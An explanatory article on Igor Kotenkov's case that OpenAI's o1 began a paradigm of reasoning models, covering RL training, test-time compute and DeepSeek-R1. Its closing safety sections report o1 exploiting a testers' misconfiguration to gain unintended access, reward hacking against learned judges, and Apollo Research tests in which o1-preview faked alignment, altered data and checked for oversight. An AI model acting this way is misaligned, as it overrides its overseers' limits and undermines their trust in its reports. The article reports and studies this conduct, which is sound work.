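# Igor Kotenkov on OpenAI's o1, reasoning models and test-time compute

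## Igor Kotenkov, his Telegram channel and the release of o1

Igor Kotenkov writes about artificial intelligence in Russian and runs the Telegram channel Сиолошная (Sioloshnaya). In September 2024 he published a long article about o1, a language model that OpenAI had announced on 12 September. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and it reported large gains in mathematics, science and programming. Kotenkov argued that o1 was more than hype and marked a new paradigm, meaning a new general method for improving AI models. Researchers now call such systems reasoning models, and they use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model does while answering rather than during training.

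### Kotenkov and Sioloshnaya

Kotenkov describes Sioloshnaya as a channel about artificial intelligence and modern technologies. His long articles also direct readers to the channel. At the end of the o1 article, he says he has worked up to writing one long article on neural networks a week, mentions that the last one was about what happens inside them, and invites readers who want more to subscribe.

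Those remarks come from prog.world's *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*, an English machine translation of the article's closing part. The page has no byline, but it can be linked to Kotenkov because the writer's final invitation calls Sioloshnaya "my" channel. This text is the only source for what follows about Kotenkov's view of o1, and its exact wording deserves little trust. For example, the model is said to learn to "filter the bazaar", a Russian idiom for watching one's tongue, translated literally. The meaning is usually clear, so paraphrase is safer than quotation.

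Kotenkov also has a profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The profile lists no employer. In 2026 he used it to publish an interactive guide to the paper on DeepSeek-V4, a very large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Chinese edition of that guide, Kotenkov's *DeepSeek-V4 论文逐页注解巡读* (2026), has 50 notes on topics such as number formats, memory use and how the model routes text between its parts.

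In the notes, Kotenkov reads technical papers line by line and explains them in ordinary language. For instance, DeepSeek's researchers confine a matrix to the Birkhoff polytope. Kotenkov complains about the name, then explains that the matrix is a four-by-four table of weights for mixing signals on their way through the network, and that confining it to the polytope means that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to one. He adds that this prevents a kind of signal growth that makes training unstable. If each layer amplified a signal by just 3 per cent, the signal would be 1.03<sup>60</sup>, or about 5.9, times as strong after 60 layers. When the paper leaves out a detail, he says that he is guessing. DeepSeek did not state how much weight it gave to one part of its training objective, so Kotenkov infers a range of 0.1 to 0.3 from the paper on the previous model. The guide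 came out more than a year and a half after the o1 article, so it shows how he works but not what he thought in 2024.

### Language models, chains of thought and reinforcement learning

A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. In the lecture *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)* (2025), Mikhail Tikhomirov, a researcher at Moscow State University, illustrates this with two exercises, filling the gap in "the first person in space was ___" and deciding whether "I ate a fried nail" or "I ate a fried steak" is more likely. A program that can do this can also write by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. Scripps News' *This is how chatbots like ChatGPT work* compares the process to the text suggestions on a phone. The comparison describes the mechanism fairly, but it gives little idea of how much a model has to learn to predict well, including facts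 of history and something about what people eat.

Models pick this up in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The pieces are words or fragments of words, and engineers call them tokens. Whenever a prediction misses, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetical operations at

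6 × (parameters active for each token) × (tokens of training text).

Kotenkov applies it to the largest version of DeepSeek-V4, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, and gets roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is about 3,000 times as many as Google used to pretrain Switch-C, a model of similar total size, about five years earlier. When o1 appeared, increasing training computation was the familiar way to improve models. Kotenkov noted in the o1 article that a new number in OpenAI's GPT series had usually meant a bigger model, a longer training run and better results.

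A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its final answer. It began as a prompting technique. Users found that a chatbot did better on hard questions if they told it to go step by step, a practice GZERO Media (2024) described in its coverage of o1's release. In IBM's *New OpenAI models break down complex tasks*, IBM engineer Chris Hay likened the new models to somebody showing their work.

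OpenAI's announcement illustrates the difference with a puzzle. In the Indonesian edition, *Belajar untuk menalar dengan LLM* (2024), the string "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" stands for "Think step by step", and the task is to decode a second message. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, split the message into words, suggested that the code might involve shifting letters, and ended with a request for more rules. The early version of o1 wrote several pages of working. It counted letters and found that every coded word was exactly twice as long as the real one, which suggested that each pair of coded letters stood for one real letter. It then tried to get from "oy" to T. With A as 1 and Z as 26, O is 15 and Y is 25. Their sum, 40, is too high to be a letter, and their difference, 10, gives the wrong letter. Their average is 20, which is T. The same rule worked for the remaining pairs,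 and the message decoded to a statement that there are three R's in "strawberry".

The model made a mistake in its working that is as instructive as the solution. It first counted 22 letters in the last coded word, tried several times to divide them into eleven pairs, and kept ending up with a stray Z. It reached the correct count of 20 only when it listed the letters with a number beside each. A model that had to answer at once would have had no written working to go back over and would have been stuck with its first count.

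Reinforcement learning can train a model to do this reliably without a prompt. In pretraining the model imitates existing text, but in reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts and the training program gives each one a score, called the reward. The model then becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Grading is easiest on checkable tasks, whose answers a computer can mark automatically, such as a sum with a known result or a program with tests. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to refine its chain of thought by catching its own mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones, and trying another approach when the current one failed.

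### What OpenAI released and what it kept back

OpenAI released two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. Its developer documentation, translated on prog.world as *OpenAI on New AI Models That Can Reason*, describes o1-preview as an early version of o1 for complex problems that require general knowledge of the world, and o1-mini as a faster and cheaper alternative. ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers could use both that day. Business and university customers had to wait until the following week, and OpenAI promised o1-mini to free users but gave no date.

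Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases o1, Its First Model With 'Reasoning' Abilities*, quoting The Verge, reports that o1-preview cost developers $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. The new models were also slower, since a long chain of thought takes time to write. Kotenkov noted that they lacked features ChatGPT's users already had, and could not open documents or images, use a calculator or run code. He thought the full o1 might come after that autumn's American presidential election, or after further safety checks. On the day of the release, the independent developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the models were not a simple step up from GPT-4o, because they made sacrifices in cost and performance to get better "reasoning" (his quotation marks).

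The first programming result OpenAI gave was o1's place in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, which meant it did better than about 89 per cent of competitors. The company also reported strong results in contest mathematics and on a test of graduate-level science, but cautioned that beating experts on the science test did not make o1 more capable than a person with a doctorate in every respect. The scores in the opening of the announcement were for o1, which the public could not yet use, and OpenAI had run it at the maximum setting of test-time compute unless it stated otherwise. Subscribers who tried o1-preview that afternoon were using an earlier model.

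OpenAI did not publish enough information for another laboratory to reproduce o1. Jerry Tworek, the company's research lead, told The Verge that o1 came from a completely new optimisation algorithm and a new set of training data made for the purpose, but the company was vague about the details. The announcement showed the model's chains of thought for a few problems that OpenAI had chosen, including the cipher, but the product hid them, so outsiders could not study the model's reasoning in ordinary use. They had almost no evidence of whether the reasoning was usually as orderly as in the samples, or whether it really led to the answer.

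ARC Prize is a competition that uses abstract puzzles to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work). Its analysis of o1, available in translation as prog.world's *OpenAI o1 Results, Testing, and Notes on the New Model*, notes that using more computation while answering improves accuracy, so any single score depends on how long the model was allowed to think. OpenAI fixed the amount of computation itself instead of letting developers choose it, hid the setting and gave no figures for efficiency. ARC Prize concluded that comparing two systems' answers no longer showed which was more intelligent, and that testers would also have to compare the computation used to produce them.

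### A useful trick or a new way to improve models

Because OpenAI left so much undisclosed, people interpreted the release in opposite ways. GZERO Media asked whether "reasoning" was the right word or a marketing term for more sophisticated pattern-matching. Some Slashdot commenters had already made up their minds. One wrote that o1 was just the old chain-of-thought technique, switched on by default and hidden from the user, with all its old limits.

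Another commenter in the same discussion had tried o1-preview on a fairly obscure programming task and was impressed. In this person's experience, earlier models either produced working code almost immediately or were hopeless, while o1-preview could find and fix its own errors. The code correctly returned 1940 for one calculation, but the test the model had written to go with it wrongly listed the expected result as 432. A single trial by an anonymous reader proves little, but it does show why not every user accepted the "nothing new" verdict.

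Enthusiasts claimed more for o1 than better code. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, published the day after the release, called it a new paradigm of scaling and predicted that OpenAI would put most of its effort there from then on. Scaling means improving models by putting more resources into them, which until then had chiefly meant more pretraining. OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, and that the obstacles to scaling these differed substantially from those of pretraining. If that held, developers had found another way to improve models at a time when many of them were worried about pretraining. Kotenkov shared this worry because he thought there might not be enough text to train the next GPT.

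The announcement could not settle whether o1 was a useful trick for mathematics and code or a method that would keep improving models as developers spent more on it, including on tasks that computers can't grade. Most of the announcement's evidence came from contests and examinations, where every question has a right answer, and a method that rewards right answers ought to do well there.

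## How reinforcement learning and longer thinking improve answers

In reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the model attempts the same checkable task several times, the training software reinforces the chains that led to right answers, and the process repeats with new tasks. After training, developers can further improve accuracy by letting the model write for longer or answer many times. OpenAI only outlined these methods for o1. DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025, and its model DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented early example.

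### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the English original of the o1 announcement, describes the method as a large-scale, very data-efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. It does not list the training tasks or the number of attempts per task. Three of the researchers gave a little more detail in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman, who had spent most of two and a half years trying to make OpenAI's models better at mathematics, recalled a version that beat every special-purpose system the team had built for its mathematics tests. When that model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to look for another approach. Lightman had doubted that a program that only predicts the next token would ever do this.

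Outsiders had to infer the rest, and they disagreed about whether o1 used search, which explores many possible lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) speculated that o1 searched or backtracked over its reasoning while answering. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a proposed roadmap for reproducing o1, gave search a central role in both training and answering. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* rejected that idea and argued that o1's reward came from outcomes a computer could verify. *o1 a technical primer* worked backwards from o1's abilities to training methods that could produce them. DeepSeek later got similar behaviour from a single model writing one chain of reasoning from start to finish. That makes the simpler account of o1, without search, plausible, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI used the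 same method.

### The training loop, step by step

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe two main models, R1-Zero and R1. They trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate, so it is the simpler example of the method. The base model had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning depends on that pretraining because it can only reinforce what the model already gets right some of the time.

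At each step, the software took 32 questions and had the model answer each one 16 times. A fixed instruction told the model to write its reasoning before its answer, with markers to separate them, but gave no advice on how to reason. The software picked each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the 16 attempts differed.

A program then marked the answers. In mathematics, the model had to put its result in a set place, such as a box, where the program could compare it with the known solution. In programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. Answers also earned a reward for keeping to the required layout. Guo and colleagues chose not to use another neural network to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing the task well.

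Next, the software compared each answer with the others to the same question. It calculated a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore makes the two successful chains more likely and the six failures less likely, and it weights each success three times as heavily as each failure.

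With seven right answers out of eight, each success would get only +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. Useful questions are those the model gets right only some of the time, so developers need harder questions as the model improves.

Comparing answers within a group also saves computation. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward will follow a half-finished answer. That network is usually about as large as the model, and predicting the reward is hard when it comes only at the end. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward with the group's average instead, so it needs no second network.

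Finally, the software updates the parameters. For each answer, it tries to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × D

where A is the advantage and ρ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ within set limits. A successful answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen far enough, which stops one lucky batch from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting, which was 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's team replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without tying it to its starting point.

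The loop ran for 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million answers. Each answer has a single advantage that applies to its whole chain of thought, and the reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning itself. A chain that reaches the right number through bad reasoning therefore gets as much credit as a sound one. Sound reasoning should still earn more credit on average because it leads to right answers more often.

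### What the training did to DeepSeek's models

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 questions that all have numerical answers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent, well above the average for human competitors, when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question.

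R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. When the team doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and length jumped. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In a published example, an intermediate version was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x and had reached a fourth-degree equation when it wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the beginning to check each step. The chains likely grew because those that included a check ended in right answers more often, so training reinforced checking, which takes more tokens.

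It is harder to say how much of this ability was new. DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematical reasoning, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They conclude that pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, and that unlocking it requires hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation. On that view, reinforcement learning made R1-Zero reliable at reasoning that its base model managed only occasionally.

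R1-Zero was awkward to use because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought and was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek's team therefore trained R1 in several stages. They first trained it to imitate thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and the resulting version scored 59.0 per cent on AIME, well below R1-Zero. A round of reinforcement learning then brought gains mainly on the kind of task that the program could mark. It raised the AIME score to 74.0 per cent, but raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general user preferences, only from 50.1 to 55.8.

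The team then had the model generate many solutions, kept the best and mixed them with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the total as about 800,000 samples. The model was trained to imitate these, then went through a final round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. Rules could not score those qualities, so the team used neural networks to judge them. It used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

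The later training stages mostly made R1 more pleasant to use. The finished model scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, against R1-Zero's 24.7. Its AIME score of 79.8 per cent was hardly higher than R1-Zero's, and it scored slightly lower on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5 per cent against 75.8.

Guo and colleagues also describe the loop's limits. Software tests take so long to run that the team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. No automatic method can reliably grade writing, and the team calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

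### Passing the ability on to smaller models

Distillation is training a model to imitate text that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek used it to train several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and released them publicly. These models learned from solutions R1 had already found, so they did not have to discover good methods by trial and error. DeepSeek reports that they reasoned better than the standard instruction-following versions of the same models.

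Kotenkov wrote in the o1 article, in prog.world's translation, that language models were already generating and checking the data they learn from. DeepSeek's distillation is a documented case, but it uses a strong model to train weaker ones. Kotenkov expected a data flywheel, in which a model instead helps train a stronger successor, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention one.

### One long chain or many attempts

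After training, developers can choose how much computation a model uses on each question. They can let it write a longer chain of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones and correct them. They can also run it many times on the same question and choose among the answers.

Thinking longer helps most when a solution is hard to produce but easy to recognise, which Brown calls a "generator verifier gap". In the Sequoia Capital interview, he compared solving a Sudoku with naming the capital of Bhutan. Someone with enough time can try many ways of filling in a Sudoku and will easily recognise the right one, but someone who does not know the capital will gain nothing from two years of thought.

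Brown also pointed to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It took about 30 seconds per move and played noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move immediately. AlphaGo's search method suited Go but does not work in poker, which Brown had studied earlier. A chain of thought, by contrast, is ordinary text, so a model can use it on almost any subject. The model can also vary the length. R1 writes less for easy questions than for hard ones, although its developers found that it still overthought simple ones.

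The benefit of repeated attempts is easier to calculate. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. With 44 attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 99 per cent. This helps to explain why DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question in training. At p = 0.1, 16 answers include at least one success to reinforce about 81 per cent of the time. Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes, since a model that misreads a question once may well misread it again.

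A right answer among the attempts is useful only if there is a way to identify it. Choosing at random from the ten attempts would succeed 10 per cent of the time, the same as asking once. A majority vote needs no outside checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the right answer turns up in 10 per cent of attempts and one particular mistake in 20 per cent, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose the mistake.

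An automatic check works much better where one exists. According to ARC Prize, Ryan Greenblatt, a leading entrant in its competition, had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them against the puzzle's solved examples. This method scored 43 per cent, while GPT-4o alone scored no more than 9 per cent in ARC Prize's own tests.

OpenAI used the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, to measure how much it helps to select well among a model's answers. A version of o1 with extra programming training wrote many candidate programs for each of six problems and could submit 50 per problem. It scored 213 points with a selection procedure, and OpenAI calculated that choosing at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without a selection procedure, which was above the gold-medal threshold. The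 contest's marking system in effect selected the programs, and human contestants could not use it on that scale.

### o1's results on AIME

OpenAI reported the following accuracy on the 2024 AIME:

| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 answers | Best of 1,000 by a learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

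The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12 per cent, or 1.8 questions out of 15, and does not explain why the appendix gives 9.3 per cent. Either way, o1 scored far higher. Even a vote among 64 of GPT-4o's answers did far worse than a single answer from o1, so repetition alone cannot account for o1's improvement. Most of it must come from the training and the longer chains of thought that go with it.

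Answering each question repeatedly raised o1's average score from 11.1 out of 15 with a single answer to 12.5 with the vote, and to 13.9 when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 answers. OpenAI's opening claim that o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States relied on the 13.9. Students submit only one answer to each question, so the 11.1 is the fairer comparison.

Voting helped much less on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, where using 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3 to 78.0 per cent. On the biology questions the score fell slightly, from 69.2 to 68.4. One would expect this if o1 tended to repeat its mistakes from one answer to the next.

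### Why equal gains cost multiplied computation

OpenAI also published two plots of o1's AIME accuracy with one answer per question. One shows accuracy against the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation spent while answering. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. ARC Prize reads the plot for answering as roughly a straight line, which means

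accuracy ≈ a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(computation)

where a is the accuracy with one unit of computation and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a and b are both 20. The model then scores 20 per cent with one unit of computation, 40 per cent with 10, 60 per cent with 100 and 80 per cent with 1,000. The first 20-point gain takes 9 extra units and the last takes 900. The line also has to flatten eventually, since no model can score above 100 per cent.

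Repeated attempts can produce the same pattern if questions vary widely in difficulty. In ten attempts, the model will often solve a question that it gets right one time in ten, and in a hundred attempts, one that it gets right one time in a hundred. If a test has about the same number of questions at each such level of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved questions.

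Greenblatt's results also followed this kind of line, but ARC Prize points out that brute-force search gives similar curves without any AI. The straight line is therefore weak evidence of how intelligently a system reasons. Brute force could solve at least half of the benchmark's puzzles, but beating the benchmark that way would take more than 100 million candidate programs per puzzle.

Different people also bear the costs of training and test-time compute. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but test-time compute costs money every time a user asks a question. OpenAI later sold the extra thinking as a separate product. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-pro and its successor o3-pro as versions designed to think longer and answer more reliably. Willison (2025) noted that o1-pro cost developers $150 per million input tokens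 and $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of o1.

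## Kotenkov's case that o1 began a new paradigm

Kotenkov thought language models kept overcoming failures that researchers had taken as proof of their limits. He argued that the usual way of improving them might soon run short of text, but that o1 could write much of the training data for its successors, and they could do the same for theirs. He also saw o1 as a first attempt at this method, with many easy improvements left to make.

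### Failures that did not last

Kotenkov says he had often seen researchers devise a task that current models fail and conclude that the models cannot plan or think. Three to five months later, a new generation of models solves it. His example, in prog.world's translation, is a paper that a speaker mentioned at the opening of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. The paper presented many problems that models had failed to solve. Kotenkov showed readers one of them and reported that the full o1, which was not yet available to the public, solved it almost every time.

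If such failures usually disappear within months, they are better evidence about the models of the time than about what language models can ever do. Anyone who claims to have found a permanent limit then has to explain why this one will last when earlier ones did not. It was also reasonable to expect o1 to be better at planning, because planning often requires noticing that a step leads nowhere and going back, as o1 did with the cipher in OpenAI's announcement.

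A single solved problem is weak evidence, though. Once researchers publish a problem, its solution can end up in training data. Short problems can also hide how errors accumulate in longer ones. A model that gets each step of a plan right 98 per cent of the time and never corrects itself will complete a ten-step plan about 82 per cent of the time, but a fifty-step plan only about 36 per cent of the time. A better test would use new problems of increasing length and record where accuracy falls. Kotenkov's pattern may also partly reflect selective memory, because people remember the "impossible" tasks that were soon solved better than those that remained unsolved for years.

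Kotenkov expected competitors to catch up with o1 first, and then open models, which anyone can download. Both happened at once when DeepSeek released R1, an open model, in January 2025, four months after o1.

### A shortage of text

Kotenkov warned that OpenAI might struggle to find enough text for its next big GPT model. Developers commonly increase a model's parameters and its training tokens together. Since computation grows with the product of the two, using 100 times as much would require a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, that would mean going from 14.8 trillion tokens to 148 trillion, and a company can't expand the supply of human-written text the way it can buy more chips.

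In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, also predicted that pretraining would meet diminishing returns that year, while reasoning would define it. Diminishing returns are a separate problem from a shortage of text, because even a developer with unlimited text could find that each gain took more compute than the last. Either problem would make a second way of improving models valuable.

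McGrew named reasoning, pretraining at scale, and the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models) as three foundations for AGI, and did not think that reasoning made pretraining obsolete. Kotenkov's view was compatible with this, because he expected o1 to supply data for the next large model. The "new paradigm" claim is easier to defend if it means that reasoning adds to pretraining than if it means that reasoning replaces it.

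### The data flywheel

Kotenkov thought the shortage would be a serious problem if o1, or perhaps an "o2", could not generate a significant part of the next model's training data. If one of them could, smarter models would produce still smarter ones, which he compared to spinning up a flywheel. He joked that once researchers had it running at full speed, humans would either be finished or finally start living.

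He discusses the idea in only a few sentences, but developers could build such a loop with the methods DeepSeek used for R1. They would keep the correct solutions from a model's many attempts at hard problems and train a new model on them. The new model could solve problems in a few attempts that took its predecessor many, so developers could solve harder problems with the same amount of computation.

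Suppose the first model solves a certain kind of problem 5 per cent of the time. In 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one success, so almost every problem of that kind yields a solution to train on. If it solves harder problems only once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts at each would yield a solution to only about 1 per cent of them. But if training on solutions to the easier problems raised the new model's success rate on the harder ones to 5 per cent, almost all of the harder problems would yield solutions too, and the process could be repeated.

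DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, set a precedent by reaching superhuman strength at Go through playing against itself, without studying any human games. But the rules of Go determine the winner, so every game gave the program a reliable score. A language model gets an equally reliable score only on checkable tasks. On other tasks, a flawed checker would let mistakes into the training data, and the next model would learn them.

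Even with a perfect checker, the loop might slow down. If the first turn improves a model by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later turn adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points.

Kotenkov's image of a flywheel suggests that each turn adds as much as the last, in which case the gains would have no ceiling, but he does not establish this. He shows that a model can help train its successor, which is enough to ease a shortage of data but does not guarantee continuing acceleration.

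R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, an illustrative figure, they would total 53 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the text used to pretrain its base model. To supply a significant part of a large model's training data, a reasoning model would have to write far more than this, or its text would have to be much more useful per token than ordinary web pages. Its text could plausibly be that useful, because a worked and checked solution to a hard problem includes steps that people often leave out when they write.

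Other researchers have since proposed a broader version of the idea. According to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have line of sight to AGI*, Richard Sutton and David Silver called for systems that learn from their own experience instead of human knowledge. Jerry Tworek, who led research on o1 at OpenAI, has left to found a company that builds simulations of human work in which AI systems can learn skills. Such simulations could provide a way to test whether an attempt worked, which the flywheel lacks outside mathematics and code. They would be useful only to the extent that success in them matched success at the real job.

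### An early experiment

Kotenkov called o1 an early experiment. He supposed that some stages of its training worked unreliably and that simple methods would improve others, because researchers had only just begun and had not yet had time to learn from their mistakes. This was a guess about OpenAI's training, but a sensible one for a new method. DeepSeek made a gain of this kind with R1-Zero, whose accuracy jumped when the team simply doubled the length limit on its answers.

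OpenAI's next results also fitted Kotenkov's expectation. In April 2025 the company released o3, the successor to o1, and reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had followed the trend seen earlier in pretraining, with more computation giving better performance. This supports the claim that o1 was near the start of a new paradigm. It is weaker support for the claim that the improvements would be easy, because getting better results by using more computation is different from fixing a clumsy method.

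Romero's similar verdict on o1 adds little support, since both writers relied on the same announcement from a company with a product to sell. The results for o3 and R1 are better evidence because they came later, and DeepSeek obtained the R1 results independently of OpenAI.

### How his forecasts turned out

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, a month after the American presidential election, as Kotenkov had thought it might. He also passed on a rumour, which he told readers was a rumour, that GPT-5, code-named Orion, would arrive by the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 but called it GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, more than five weeks after the quarter had ended.

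He was more cautious about how good GPT-5 would be, writing that its gains in skill might be quite different from those of earlier generations, for better or for worse. Many people were disappointed at first. On the day of release, Krietzberg (2025) described it in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* as more of an upgrade than a great leap, and quoted a researcher who thought it was better than its predecessors but fell short of expectations. OpenAI called it a significant step towards AGI, but the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* found the company's arguments for this unspectacular and asked whether AI had reached a plateau.

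Kotenkov's caution looks wise beside those reactions, but it would have been equally consistent with a great success. The early reactions were also a poor guide to what came later. By November 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano was discussing the chance of superintelligence within a year.

OpenAI emphasised in September 2024 that o1 belonged to a separate family of models with different uses, and Kotenkov repeated this. OpenAI later brought the two families together under the GPT-5 name. Its November announcement *GPT‑5.1* (2025) presents two versions of one product. GPT-5.1 Instant is the model people use most, and GPT-5.1 Thinking is the advanced reasoning model, which OpenAI had made faster on simple tasks and more persistent on hard ones.

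The separation Kotenkov reported did not last, but its end helps his larger argument. If o1 had been a specialist tool for mathematics and code, OpenAI could have kept it as a separate product line. Instead, the company made reasoning part of its main product within a year, while keeping a quicker model for questions that do not need it.

### What he made of the safety tests

OpenAI tests major models for safety before releasing them. Kotenkov explained that the tests ranged from how easily someone could make a model swear to whether it could spread and survive without human help. He thought o1's chain of thought was an advantage for safety, because a model that reasons before it answers is much better at resisting provocation and following the rules OpenAI tries to build in.

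This is plausible. A user might disguise a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and a model that answers at once may continue the scene. A model that first works out what the user is asking for has a chance to recognize that the rule forbids it. But reasoning helps with almost any goal, including one the developers did not intend.

Kotenkov was uneasy about one result from a test of hacking skills. A fault made the exercise impossible to complete as planned, and o1 obtained the answer by exploiting a mistake in how the testers had set up their own system. He linked this to instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as resources and access, because these are useful for almost any goal. OpenAI had already made this link in its safety report on o1, which also described the behaviour as benign.

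In this incident, o1 gained access that nobody had meant it to have, because the access helped with its task. One incident cannot show that different goals lead to the same behaviour. Kotenkov pointed out that nobody had asked o1 to gain this access, but nobody had strictly forbidden it either. This suggests the less dramatic explanation that o1 was just doing the task it was given. The testers wanted to measure hacking skill, but they asked for a secret piece of text, and o1 produced it. Training that rewards the right answer, however the model reaches it, could well encourage such behaviour, although the incident does not prove that it did.

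Kotenkov did not think that language models were sophisticated enough to plot against people, deliberately break something and then lie about it. But he thought that people did not fully control them, and that models were already generating and checking the data they learned from. He advised being careful what you wish for, and joked about asking an AI to remove the people from the background.

Kotenkov presents the flywheel, in which models write and check the training material for their successors, as the great promise of o1, but his remark about data mentions the same practice as a worry. He does not try to reconcile the two views. When models do this work, people read a smaller share of the material, so a bad habit that the checker misses can pass from one generation to the next.

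### Outside tests and Christiano's warning

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had examined o1-preview and found that it had the basic capabilities for simple "in-context scheming", which means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developers' wishes. In some tests the model pretended to share its developers' aims because this would help it reach a different goal. It sometimes altered data to make its actions look more acceptable. An earlier version with less safety training looked for signs of oversight before it acted.

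Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave and was measuring its capabilities, not its inclinations, so the results do not show that o1-preview would scheme against ordinary users. If Kotenkov meant that models could not plot or deceive at all, the results show that he was too confident. But Apollo's tests were simple, and they did not contradict him if he meant only that models could not plot or deceive well enough to cause serious harm.

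METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities in the time it had access to them. Their measured performance might therefore understate what they could do with better tools or more careful prompting, though this was not evidence that they were dangerous.

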